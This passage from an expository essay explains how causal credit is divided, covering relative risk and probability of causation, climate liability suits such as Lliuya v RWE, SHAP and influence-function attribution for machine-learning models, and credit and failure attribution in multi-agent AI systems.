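*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates the difference with two exposed people, A and B, and their unexposed twins. A dies during the study, A's twin dies later but before it ends, and B and B's twin survive. One of the two people in each group died, so the relative risk is 1 and the excess fraction is 0. Yet the exposure hastened the only death among the exposed. Comparing death *rates* only partly accounts for timing. If the study lasts ten years and A dies after five and the twin after eight, there is one death in 15 person-years with the exposure and one in 18 without it. The excess fraction calculated from these rates is one sixth, even though the exposure contributed to all of the exposed deaths.

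Larger samples don't solve this problem. Suppose 1,000 exposed workers have 20 cases of a disease in each of two years, and we know they would have had 10 in each year without the exposure. Both of the following histories fit those figures.

| Falls ill with the exposure | Falls ill without it | Workers in history 1 | Workers in history 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | Year 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 1 | Year 2 | 0 | 10 |
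| Year 1 | Not within two years | 10 | 0 |
| Year 2 | Year 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Year 2 | Not within two years | 10 | 20 |

The exposure played a part in 20 of the 40 cases in history 1 and in 30 of the 40 in history 2. Nobody can observe the same worker both with and without the exposure, so researchers cannot tell from the yearly figures which history is true. They would need to know something about how the disease develops.

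A civil court usually asks whether an exposure more likely than not caused a particular person's disease. For a relative risk RR, the excess fraction among exposed people is (RR − 1)/RR, which is more than half when RR is above 2. According to *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces, the general population*, insurers in some countries accept a cancer as work-related if the exposure doubles the risk. But *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to equate the fraction calculated from rates with the probability that the exposure contributed to one person's disease, known as the probability of causation.

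The fallacy can mislead a court in either direction. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, explains that the fraction is only a lower bound on the probability of causation. A relative risk below 2 therefore doesn't show that the exposure probably played no part. Even the lower bound applies only to a typical exposed person. Suppose half of a factory's workers breathe heavy dust that quadruples their risk, and the other half breathe light dust that does nothing. The average relative risk is 2.5, which suggests a probability of at least 60%, but the probability for a worker in the light dust is zero. An AI that gives a patient such a figure should say that it is a minimum and whom it applies to.

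Compensation schemes use these probabilities despite the difficulties. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) report in *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* that since 2005 South Korean officials have calculated them for workers with radiation-related cancers.

### Climate damage from a single company

Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so nobody can trace a heatwave to one company's emissions. An early proposal for climate lawsuits used the same reasoning as the excess fraction. If warming has tripled the risk of a flood, it accounts for two-thirds of the risk, and emitters should pay for two-thirds of the damage in proportion to their emissions. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, object that the damage often depends on how severe an event is, not just how likely. They instead estimate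 what one company's emissions cost the world by leaving them out:

1. They run a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then again without Chevron's. The difference is about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020.
2. They use 80 runs of more detailed climate models to convert this into a change in the temperature of the five hottest days of each year in each region.
3. They estimate how much income each region lost to the additional heat, using the past relationship between extreme heat and economic growth.

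For 1991–2020, the result for Chevron is $1.98 trillion, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. For all 111 companies in the study it is $28 trillion.

This is the leave-one-out measure, which failed for the patch, but here the separate losses nearly add up to the joint loss. The losses attributed to the five largest emitters total $9.4 trillion when each is removed separately and about $9 trillion when all five are removed together. The totals are close because losses in the model rise almost in proportion to emissions, by $834 billion for each additional percentage point of the world total, so no company's emissions make another's redundant. The Shapley value would give much the same shares.

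The estimate depends on accounting choices as well as climate science. It includes the emissions from burning the fuel Chevron sold, which one could also attribute to the drivers and power stations that burned it. It assumes that no other company would have sold more oil if Chevron had sold less, and it does not subtract the benefits of the energy. It also depends on the start date. A company responsible for 5% of emissions would have caused $4.2 trillion in losses counting from 1850, but $2.5 trillion counting from 1990. Estimates for single events are even less certain. For the 2010 Russian heatwave, Chevron's estimated effect ranges from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

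Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, studied 213 heatwaves and 180 fossil-fuel and cement producers. They estimate that the world was 1.30°C warmer in 2023 than in 1850–1900, and that the producers account for 0.67°C of this, with the 14 largest accounting for half of that 0.67°C. They found that each producer's emissions were enough to make possible 16 to 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in the preindustrial climate. According to Carbon Brief's *Study links world’s top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense*, Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, though they made the average heatwave only 0.04°C hotter.

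These counts are not shares, because 180 producers with at least 16 heatwaves each add up to at least 2,880, more than thirteen times the number of heatwaves in the study. When an event was almost impossible before, a small amount of warming can multiply its probability enormously, and several producers can each have caused enough warming to do that. The contributions in degrees are much more suitable for dividing responsibility. The sample is also uneven, since only nine of the 226 heatwaves in the original database were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean.

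### Lliuya v RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, owns a house below a glacial lake that has grown as the glacier above it melts. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for part of the cost of flood protection. His method was much simpler than a climate model. He wanted RWE to pay a share of the cost equal to its estimated share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions, which was 0.38% by the time of the appeal ruling. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts this at roughly €17,000.

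That percentage depends on which emissions one counts. RWE produced 0.38% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions but 0.24% of the total, according to *Haftung für globale Emissionen* (2025), a briefing by the German Bundestag's research service. Using the lower figure would cut a €17,000 bill to about €10,700.

A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. It reasoned, as the law firm Ashurst explains, that the flood risk would remain without RWE's emissions. On 28 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm held that, if the facts Lliuya alleged were true, RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the harm, regardless of other emitters' contributions. The two courts may have been thinking of different outcomes, because without RWE there would still be a flood risk, but it would be slightly smaller.

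The Hamm court also rejected RWE's argument that 0.38% was too little to matter. It said that a contribution should be compared with those of other emitters, not with the total, and that by this standard RWE's was large, though an ordinary citizen's would still be too small. It held that RWE could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s, and that neither its government permits nor the distance to Peru protected it from liability. If there had been a real threat, the court said, RWE might have had to pay in proportion to its emissions. *Climate Liability after Lliuya v RWE* (Schirmer, 2025) defends that rule as an ordinary use of several liability.

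Lliuya lost because the court did not accept that his house was in danger. Its experts put the chance of floodwater reaching the house within 30 years at about 1%. They expected any flood there to be only a few centimetres deep, according to EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025). Lliuya wanted the court to multiply the probability by a "climate factor" of two to four because warming is making the mountainsides less stable. The court replied that its experts had already allowed for climate change, and that even the multiplied probability would be too low.

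Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) explains that the court's remarks on liability don't bind other courts because they weren't necessary for dismissing the claim. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the court also didn't have to decide how much RWE's emissions had contributed to melting the glacier. It therefore never tested whether a company with 0.38% of the emissions had caused 0.38% of the danger.

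## Crediting model inputs and training data

People who build machine-learning models can run a model again with a different input, or train it again without some of its data, and see what changes. The court in Hamm had no similar way to test what would have happened in the twentieth century without RWE's emissions.

These two experiments measure different things. If a lender's model turns down an applicant, changing her recorded income shows how much that input mattered to her score. Retraining the model without last year's defaulters shows how their records affected everyone's scores. Her income may be decisive even if removing any single training record would have made no difference.

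### Removing an input

The best-known method for inputs is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It treats a model's inputs as the contributors and its output for one case as the outcome, and gives each input its Shapley value. The hard part is calculating v(S). A model that expects an income cannot run without one, so removing the income means replacing it with something. SHAP draws replacement values from other cases and averages the results:

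v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_R) − average output over all cases.

Here f is the model, x_S the actual values of the inputs in S, and X_R the replacement values for the rest. The shares add up to the gap between this applicant's score and the average score of all applicants, which may not be the comparison she cares about. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) mentions an applicant who wants to know why she received an average score instead of a better one; her shares would add up to zero.

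Researchers also disagree about where the replacement values should come from. Suppose a model scores applicants 1 if they have a high income and 0 if they don't, and ignores whether they have a degree. Half of the applicants have both a degree and a high income, and the other half have neither. An applicant who has both gets a 1, which is 0.5 above the average.

| Where the replacement values come from | Credit to income | Credit to degree |
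| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal: all applicants | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional: applicants who match on the inputs we kept | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal: what would follow from setting the inputs we kept, if degrees raise incomes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, if family wealth leads to both | 0.5 | 0 |

If we keep only the degree, the marginal method samples an income from the whole population, so the average score is 0.5 and the degree adds nothing. The conditional method samples an income from people with degrees, who all earn a lot, so the degree is as informative as the income. The causal method needs a structural causal model to work out how giving someone a degree would affect her income. The names can be confusing. Many people call the marginal method "interventional" because it sets the model's inputs directly.

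Critics of the marginal method object that it tests the model on impossible applicants, in this case people with a degree and a low income, who never appear in the data. Critics of the conditional method object that it credits inputs the model never uses. Watson argues that the right choice depends on who is asking and why. An auditor checking whether the lender's software uses degrees needs the marginal version, because the conditional version would wrongly implicate software that ignores them. Someone deciding whether to study for a degree to get a loan needs the causal version.

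### The prediction and the event

All of these versions divide credit for the score, not for whether the applicant will repay the loan. Suppose a hospital's model gives patients who take blood-pressure tablets a higher predicted risk of a heart attack, because such patients had more heart attacks than others in the training data. SHAP would correctly credit the tablets with raising a patient's predicted risk. But the tablets may well have lowered her actual risk, and she could have a heart attack if she stopped taking them to improve her score.

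If someone asks an AI what caused a patient's heart attack, the AI needs a v(S) that describes patients, which it can get from experiments or from a causal model of the disease. Running the hospital's model on altered inputs gives only a v(S) that describes the model, no matter how many times the AI runs it.

### Changing the inputs gradually

SHAP switches each input from its replacement value to its actual value in one jump. We could instead divide each change into many small steps and average over every order in which all the steps could happen. With enough steps, the inputs advance at nearly the same pace in almost every order, so the path stays close to a straight line from the baseline to the actual values. In the limit, the average becomes an integral along that line. Game theorists call the result the Aumann–Shapley value, and in machine learning it is known as *integrated gradients*.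 With baseline x′ and actual values x, the credit to input i is

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

To apply this to the patch, we need a formula that also works when A, B and C are between 0 and 1. We can use F = A × (B + C − BC), which matches all eight values of v. Increasing all three variables together from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley shares, with A receiving the integral of 2t − t², which is 2/3, and B and C each receiving the integral of t − t², which is 1/6.

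But F = A² × (B + C − BC) also matches all eight values, and it gives A 5/6 of the credit and B and C 1/12 each. The case provides no basis for choosing between the formulas, because they differ only at intermediate inputs and a flaw is either found or not. A neural network has an output for intermediate inputs, so the method gives a definite answer for it, though that answer may depend on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

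Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, treat the intermediate values as useful information. They consider a loan applicant with no checking account and a poor credit history. Part of the improvement from changing both comes only from the combination, and the Shapley value splits that part equally. Their method divides it according to how the joint effect builds up as the inputs change, which shifts 7.4% of the total improvement from credit history to the checking account. In a German credit dataset, this approach changed the ranking of the inputs in 12.3% of cases. Categorical inputs have no halfway point, so the method mixes the model's predictions for the two ends. A different way of filling in the middle could give a different split.

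### Impossibility results

People often use attributions to guess how a model would respond to a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on this for methods that satisfy efficiency and linearity (additivity extended to multiples of an outcome), which include SHAP and integrated gradients. If the model could be any of a rich class, such as neural networks, these attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a slight change in an input would change the output.

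Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. If an applicant scores 0.8 and the average is 0.5, SHAP gives her income a credit of 0.3. Two models could both produce these numbers, and so the same credit, even if a small pay rise would raise her score under one and lower it under the other.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no single attribution method can always point people towards a change that would help them while treating nearly identical people alike. Suppose a lender approves loans of up to $2,000 or at least $4,000, and applicants will change their request by at most $1,000. Someone asking for $2,900 needs to ask for less, and someone asking for $3,100 needs to ask for more. Somewhere between those amounts the advice must switch, so two nearly identical applicants will get opposite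 advice.

These theorems rule out only general guarantees. If a model is known to be linear, an attribution shows how the output responds to a change. The lender could tell the applicant at $3,000 about both options. Anyone with access to a model can also raise the income slightly and run it again. This is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to decide exactly what you want to know and then test the model for that. The theorems also allow us to divide credit for an outcome that has already happened. Although it isn't a forecast, A's 2/3 share of the patch is still a correct average of marginal contributions.

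### Removing a training example

The direct way to credit a training example is to retrain the model without it. The starting parameters and the order of the data are usually random, so two models trained on identical data will differ. Researchers therefore average over several runs to separate the example's effect from chance. Doing this for each of millions of examples would take too much computation.

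*Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, set out the derivation:

1. Instead of removing example z, give it slightly less weight in training.
2. Calculate how the best parameters θ would shift. This depends on the gradient ∇L(z), which is how z's training loss changes with the parameters, and on the Hessian H, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves.
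3. Multiply by the gradient of the behaviour of interest, f, to convert the shift in parameters into a change in behaviour.
4. Assume that removing z completely has the same effect, scaled up.

With N training examples, the estimated change in f is

(1/N) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

For example, a one-parameter model that learns the average of 1, 2 and 6 by minimising half the squared error has a parameter of 3. Without the 6, the parameter would be 1.5, a drop of 1.5. The formula gives 1/3 × (3 − 6), a drop of 1. The error comes from the last step and shrinks as the data grow, to about 0.1% with a thousand numbers.

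The problems are more serious for neural networks. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it, but a neural network's loss can have many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching any. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) lists this among the reasons the estimates can differ from the results of real retraining. The Hessian would also have about 15 quadrillion entries for GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, so every practical method compresses or approximates it.

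In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) also compress the gradient of each training example. They applied their method to a 70-billion-parameter model and the 3.8 million examples used to fine-tune it. At the method's most accurate setting, the index took 200 hours to prepare and about 1.4 terabytes to store. Scoring every example against 1,000 queries then took 14 minutes.

*Unrolled differentiation* avoids the assumption about the minimum by following the training run itself. Let s_t be the effect of z's weight on the parameters after t steps. For plain gradient descent with step size η,

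s_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) s_t − η∇L(z, θ_t),

where I is the identity matrix, H_t is the Hessian at that step, and the last term is zero when the step doesn't use z. Each step carries forward the effect of earlier ones and adds whatever z contributes now. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, describe two versions. MAGIC works backwards through the whole run and gets the score of every example for one query. SOURCE is an approximation that divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. Both need saved copies of the model from during training, which companies that release only the final model do not provide.

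All these methods estimate the effect of removing one example. Like the leave-one-out measure, they therefore give no credit to either of two identical examples if the model needs only one. *Data Shapley*, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019, would split the credit between them. It gives each example its Shapley value, where v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on S. In practice, researchers estimate these values by sampling.

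Quirke and colleagues write that computing Shapley values could in principle solve data attribution exactly. Training on every subset would give every v(S), but the Shapley value is only one of several ways to divide credit from those results.

### Adding up the scores

Large-scale methods depend on one more assumption, which Quirke and colleagues state openly. The effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone:

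effect of removing S ≈ sum, over every z in S, of the effect of removing z.

This assumption differs from the additivity axiom behind the Shapley value, which is about adding outcomes, not contributors. The assumption is convenient because N scores are enough to predict the effect of removing any of the 2ᴺ possible sets. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) explains that finding the hundred most influential examples then means taking the top hundred from a list. But the list ignores interactions, so near-duplicates can fill the top even though most of them add nothing to the rest. The assumption also fails for substitutes such as B and C, because it implies that losing both has no effect.

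### Checking the scores by retraining

The usual test of these scores is the *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS. To calculate it, researchers

1. choose M random subsets of the training data, often 100 subsets that each contain half of it;
2. train several models on each subset and average their behaviour on a query;
3. predict that behaviour by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset;
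4. calculate the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the results, which compares only how the two rank the subsets.

They then average over many queries. A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relationship. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) uses the term *expected leave-some-out retraining* for the measured results, expressed as the change from a model trained on all the data. "Expected" means averaged over repeated runs.

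Quirke and colleagues calculated the LDS for four methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, by training 400 models.

| Method | Type | LDS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | unrolled differentiation | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | approximate unrolling | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | influence function | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | influence function with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC also makes its predictions by summing individual scores, so the other three must have been held back here by poor estimates of the individual effects, not by the summing. Wang and colleagues showed that better approximations help. They raised the LDS of influence functions to around 0.5 in many of their experiments by handling the Hessian more accurately, and often to 0.6 by averaging over several trained models.

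Li and colleagues also compared their scores with the effects of removing single examples. They took 1,024 passages of text and chose 50 at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all 1,024 passages and once without each of the 50, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Within each seed, every run had the same starting parameters and the same order of data, so the missing passage was the only difference. They then measured how each removal changed the model's loss on 487 other passages.

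The average correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method. If the scores and effects were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.397 would mean that, given two passages, LoRIF would pick the more helpful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for finding passages worth a closer look but a poor basis for paying their authors.

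Some of the shortfall may come from measurement noise. If half the variation in the measured effects were due to chance, even a perfect method would have an expected correlation of only about 0.7. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections to the LDS for this kind of noise.

Weak scores for individual passages can still identify groups that matter. In another experiment on the full set of 232,585 passages, Li and colleagues removed the 128 passages with the highest LoRIF scores for each of ten queries. The model's perplexity on the query, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose by 0.87 on average. When they removed the 128 lowest-scoring passages instead, perplexity fell by 0.07.

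### Objections to the linear score

A high LDS does not show that a division of credit is right. Suppose A, B and C are training examples, and the pairs AB, AC and BC give outcomes of 1, 1 and 0. The leave-one-out figures of 1, 0 and 0 predict these outcomes exactly. The Shapley shares predict 5/6, 5/6 and 1/3, which ranks the pairs in the same order. Both therefore get a perfect LDS, although the first gives B no credit and the second gives it a sixth. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that very different value functions can produce the same individual scores, so a test of those scores cannot distinguish the functions.

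Training on random halves of the data is also a poor test when many examples carry the same information. According to *Concept-TRAK* (2025), many attributes in a standard set of celebrity photographs appear in more than half of the pictures. A random half therefore still contains plenty of examples of such an attribute. The effect of removing them may appear suddenly, once enough are gone.

In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) reject the LDS for image generators and test only the top-ranked examples. They generate 20 images, remove the 2% of the training data that scored highest for each, retrain from scratch, and generate the images again from the same random seeds. With their own method on one dataset, about 90% of the time an image changed more than it would have after random removals.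 This directly tests whether the chosen data mattered, but they remove the data for all 20 images at once, up to 40% of the total, so an image may have changed because of data removed for another.

Others test whether the scores are useful. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic examples and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at every task, and simpler tools, including classifiers that recognise harmful text, sometimes performed just as well. That is a good reason to use a classifier to clean a dataset, but it has no bearing on causal credit, because a classifier can recognise a toxic passage without estimating its effect on the model.

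### What it costs to rerun history

Courts and epidemiologists usually have to infer the missing values of v(S) from a causal model, but a developer can measure at least some of them. Li and colleagues made 50 measurements of the effect of removing each passage.

The computation required grows quickly, however. Extending the test from 50 passages to all 1,024 would have taken 51,250 training runs, and it still wouldn't have removed any two passages together. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) estimates that the standard tests typically need hundreds or even thousands of retrained models. For text-to-image generators, *Concept-TRAK* puts the training time for one barely adequate model at about eight days on a single graphics processor, so the 64 or more models needed for an LDS would take over 500 days.

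For the largest models, researchers therefore use substitutes for retraining. Li and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more likely it became to produce the text in question. This shows the effect of training on the examples again, which may differ from the effect of never having trained on them. On GPT-2 small, where they could run both tests, the methods that did well on one mostly did well on the other.

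Even unlimited retraining would show only how the model would have differed. A developer could train a model without one novelist's books and measure exactly how its writing changed. But to find out how many more copies she would have sold, someone would still have to estimate what her readers would have done.

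## Crediting AI agents that work together

A team of AI agents usually produces a single result. Suppose a planning agent splits a research question into parts, two worker agents search the web, and the planner writes the final answer. Knowing whether the answer is right doesn't show which agents helped. This matters for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded behaviour more common. If all three agents get the same reward, a worker that returned nonsense is reinforced as much as one that found the answer. Researchers call the task of working out each agent's own reward *credit assignment*.

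### Masking one worker at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces a method called SHARP for teams like this one, in which the planner and the workers are all the same language model with different instructions. After each run, SHARP

1. gives the final answer a score R, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong;
2. masks one worker's reply, keeps the other workers' replies as they were, and scores the answer the team reaches without it;
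3. credits that worker with the difference;
4. credits the planner with an average of its workers' positive scores.

In symbols,

credit of worker m = R(run) − R(run with m masked)
credit of planner = λ × average over workers of max(credit, 0),

where λ is a constant. Each agent's reward is 0.9 times R, plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus 0.1 times a score for using its tools correctly. Training then reinforces whatever earned more than the average of several attempts at the same question.

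In the paper, a worker's credit is 1 if the planner is right only when it sees the worker's reply, and −1 if the planner is right only when the reply is masked. For example, one question was what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. A worker found the figure of 92%, and the planner guessed 85% with that reply masked, so the worker's credit was 1. Another worker was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781 and replied, correctly, that no formal parties existed yet. The paper classes this worker as harmful because the planner gave the expected answer, Democratic-Republican, only when the reply was masked. The credits can therefore be wrong when the answer key is wrong.

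### What SHARP leaves out

SHARP's worker credit is the leave-one-out measure, though the paper describes it as an approximation of the Shapley value. For n agents, the Shapley value gives a weight of only 1/n to the effect of adding an agent to all the others. The rest of the weight goes to the effects of adding it to smaller teams, which SHARP never tests.

The difference matters when agents are substitutes. If both workers find the right answer, each gets 0, as B and C did for their patches, and the planner gets their average, which is also 0. After training with SHARP, 13.0% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. The paper suggests that many of the rest were redundant or neutral. A call that achieved nothing and a call that another worker duplicated both score 0, so the figures don't show how many of those calls were wasted.

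This may not be a serious fault for training the workers. The second term in a worker's credit doesn't depend on how good its own reply was, so as long as the others' work stays the same, the worker can raise its credit only by improving the team's result. That is what the developer wants, and it doesn't require shares that add up to the whole.

The planner's credit is harder to defend. Suppose each worker independently finds the answer 90% of the time, and the planner succeeds only if at least one of them does. Adding a second worker raises the chance of success from 90% to 99%. But it reduces the planner's expected credit from 0.9λ to 0.09λ, because the planner now gets credit only when exactly one worker succeeds, and then only half as much. Even with the shared reward, the planner has a higher expected reward with one worker whenever λ is above 1/9. A team trained this way could learn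 not to use backup workers even when they would make success more likely.

Masking can also miss a worker's indirect effects. Suppose one worker identifies an inventor and a second uses the name to look up the inventor's birthplace, which is the answer. If we mask the first reply and keep the second, the second still contains the birthplace, so the first worker gets no credit. Epidemiologists make the same mistake when they set smoking to zero but leave blood pressure unchanged.

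SHARP still beat the other methods in the paper's tests with an eight-billion-parameter model. It averaged 32.6 across four sets of questions, compared with 30.8 for MATPO, which trains a similar team on the shared reward, and 27.9 for a single trained agent. On MuSiQue, the set that supplied the training questions, the score rose from 47.0 to 50.8. Crediting only the planner gave 47.6, and crediting only the workers gave 48.0. The MuSiQue test has just 200 questions, so the choice of questions alone could move a score by three or four points. The extra comparisons nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, though the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens to answer a question.

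### Sampling smaller teams

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) estimates the Shapley value by sampling different sets of agents, so two workers who find the same answer can both get some credit. It also simulates how the remaining agents would have responded to a change, whereas SHARP keeps their work fixed. MACIE is meant to explain the behaviour of agents that have finished training.

Weinberg tested MACIE on four simulated tasks, some cooperative and some competitive. The calculation took an average of 0.79 seconds per dataset on an ordinary processor. As evidence of accuracy, Weinberg reports that the average size of an agent's credit was 5.07, with a standard deviation below 0.05. That may show the estimates are stable, but it doesn't show that the right agents got the credit. MACIE also calculates a "synergy index" to separate what agents achieve together from what they contribute individually.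 A separate index is necessary because Shapley shares add up to the whole outcome however well the agents cooperate. The index reached 0.461 in cooperative tasks.

Sampling takes little compute in a simulation, but a team of language models would have to produce a new answer for every set of workers. With five workers, there are 32 possible sets, while SHARP needs only five comparisons per run.

### What makes an error decisive

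A developer whose agents have just failed at a task may not need a score for each of them. In *failure attribution*, a model reads the record of the failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, follow a definition that has been common since 2025. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to respond. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. With R as before, step t qualifies if

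R(run) = 0 and R(run with step t corrected) = 1.

This is the but-for test, with failure as the outcome and a correct step as the baseline, so it fails under overdetermination. Suppose a report needs two figures, and agents B and C each get one wrong. Correcting only one figure leaves the report wrong, so the run has no decisive error, although the NESS test would count both errors as causes.

The earliest-error rule selects an agent's original mistake even if a checker should have caught it. Chen and colleagues select the checker's step instead, so the two definitions can label the same log differently. Language models' outputs also vary between runs, so a correction may make success more likely without guaranteeing it.

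### Benchmarks with one right answer

The first widely used benchmark, Who&When, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. A program had assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, and people had designed it in the other 58. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report that the original study's accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 25.5% for the program-assembled teams and 8.8% for the human-designed ones. A method that always named the last step, without reading the run, would have scored 12% on the human-designed teams.

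Some of the difficulty came from missing information, because the logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, from April 2026, records the inputs, the agents' roles and the design of the system, and lets researchers rerun each case. Chen and colleagues hid some of this information to see how much it helped.

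| What the model could use | Correct agent | Correct step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, roles and system design | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything in the record | 66% | 30% |
| Everything, and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

Rerunning the system helped less than one might expect, given that the definition depends on what would have happened after a correction. The model in these tests also had the right answer to the task. Without that answer, its accuracy using the full record fell to 59% for agents and 26% for steps.

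Another approach is to create failures whose cause is known. *AgenTracer* labels failed runs using replays and deliberately inserted faults. A small model trained on those labels beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *Who&When Pro* (July 2026) applies the idea on a larger scale. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step, inserts an error there, and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the errors that turn success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs. Each label has much stronger causal support than an expert's opinion, because the same run succeeded without the error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests its method on the 1,750 text runs with several agents, and leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum.

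### Checking how agents use information

Guo and colleagues' method, BLADE, looks for the point where an agent misused what another had passed to it. In one of their examples, a piece of code correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. BLADE works in three stages:

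1. For each step, a model estimates which earlier steps it depended on.
2. The model checks up to two of those handoffs per step, and judges whether the receiving agent used the information properly, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.
3. The model reads the whole run again, together with these findings, and chooses the decisive step. It may choose any step, including one with no finding against it.

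Guo and colleagues compared this with giving the same model the whole log at once. The model didn't have the reference answer in either case. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Runs | Type of failure | Agent, BLADE | Step, whole log at once | Step, BLADE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team designed by people | natural | 58.6 | 24.1 | 31.0 |
| Team assembled by a program | natural | 66.7 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
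| Magentic-One, an orchestrator with specialists | inserted | 84.0 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| DyLAN, a debate | inserted | 59.2 | 52.6 | 56.6 |
| MetaGPT, a pipeline | inserted | 65.4 | 54.3 | 65.4 |

The average step accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 52.0% for the simpler method. Knowing which steps depended on which gave mixed results. Adding the findings about how agents used the information raised step accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in the four sets where Guo and colleagues tested this separately. The first row covers only 58 runs, so a gain of 3.4 points there equals two runs.

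The first and third rows both come from Magentic-One, but the model found the decisive step in 31% of the natural failures and 81% of the inserted ones. The runs differ in other ways, but inserted errors are probably easier to find, partly because the run was otherwise going well. The runs with inserted errors also exclude the hardest cases for the definition, such as a run with two independent errors that would each have caused failure.

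Inserted errors can also leave traces. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, the inserted step was the only one that didn't match a separate record of the orchestrator's instructions. Guo and colleagues removed that record before testing. Anyone who left it in could get a high score by comparing the steps with the record, without understanding the failure.

### Failures without a decisive step

Naagarajan and Streif looked for a stricter kind of decisive step, after which success was no longer possible. They used simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, where success depends on the final state of a database. They replayed each run to find the first change that made the correct final state unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. The proportion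 of failures with such a change varied by agent and task, from none in one set of airline runs to 87% in a set of telecoms runs.

When a failure has no verified decisive step, by convention the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is normally at the end. Always choosing the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time in the three sets where giving up was most common. For failures with a verified decisive step, rules based on position did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best position-based rule. Several published methods beat that rule on Who&When, but none of the methods they tested beat it on runs where the agent gave up.

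They also asked a language model to find the decisive step in one set of airline runs. Its choices matched the labels 41% of the time. This rose to 85% after they told it to choose the step where the agent gave up in runs where the agent had simply stopped. Most of its apparent errors had come from defining the decisive step differently.

### Whether several answers can be right

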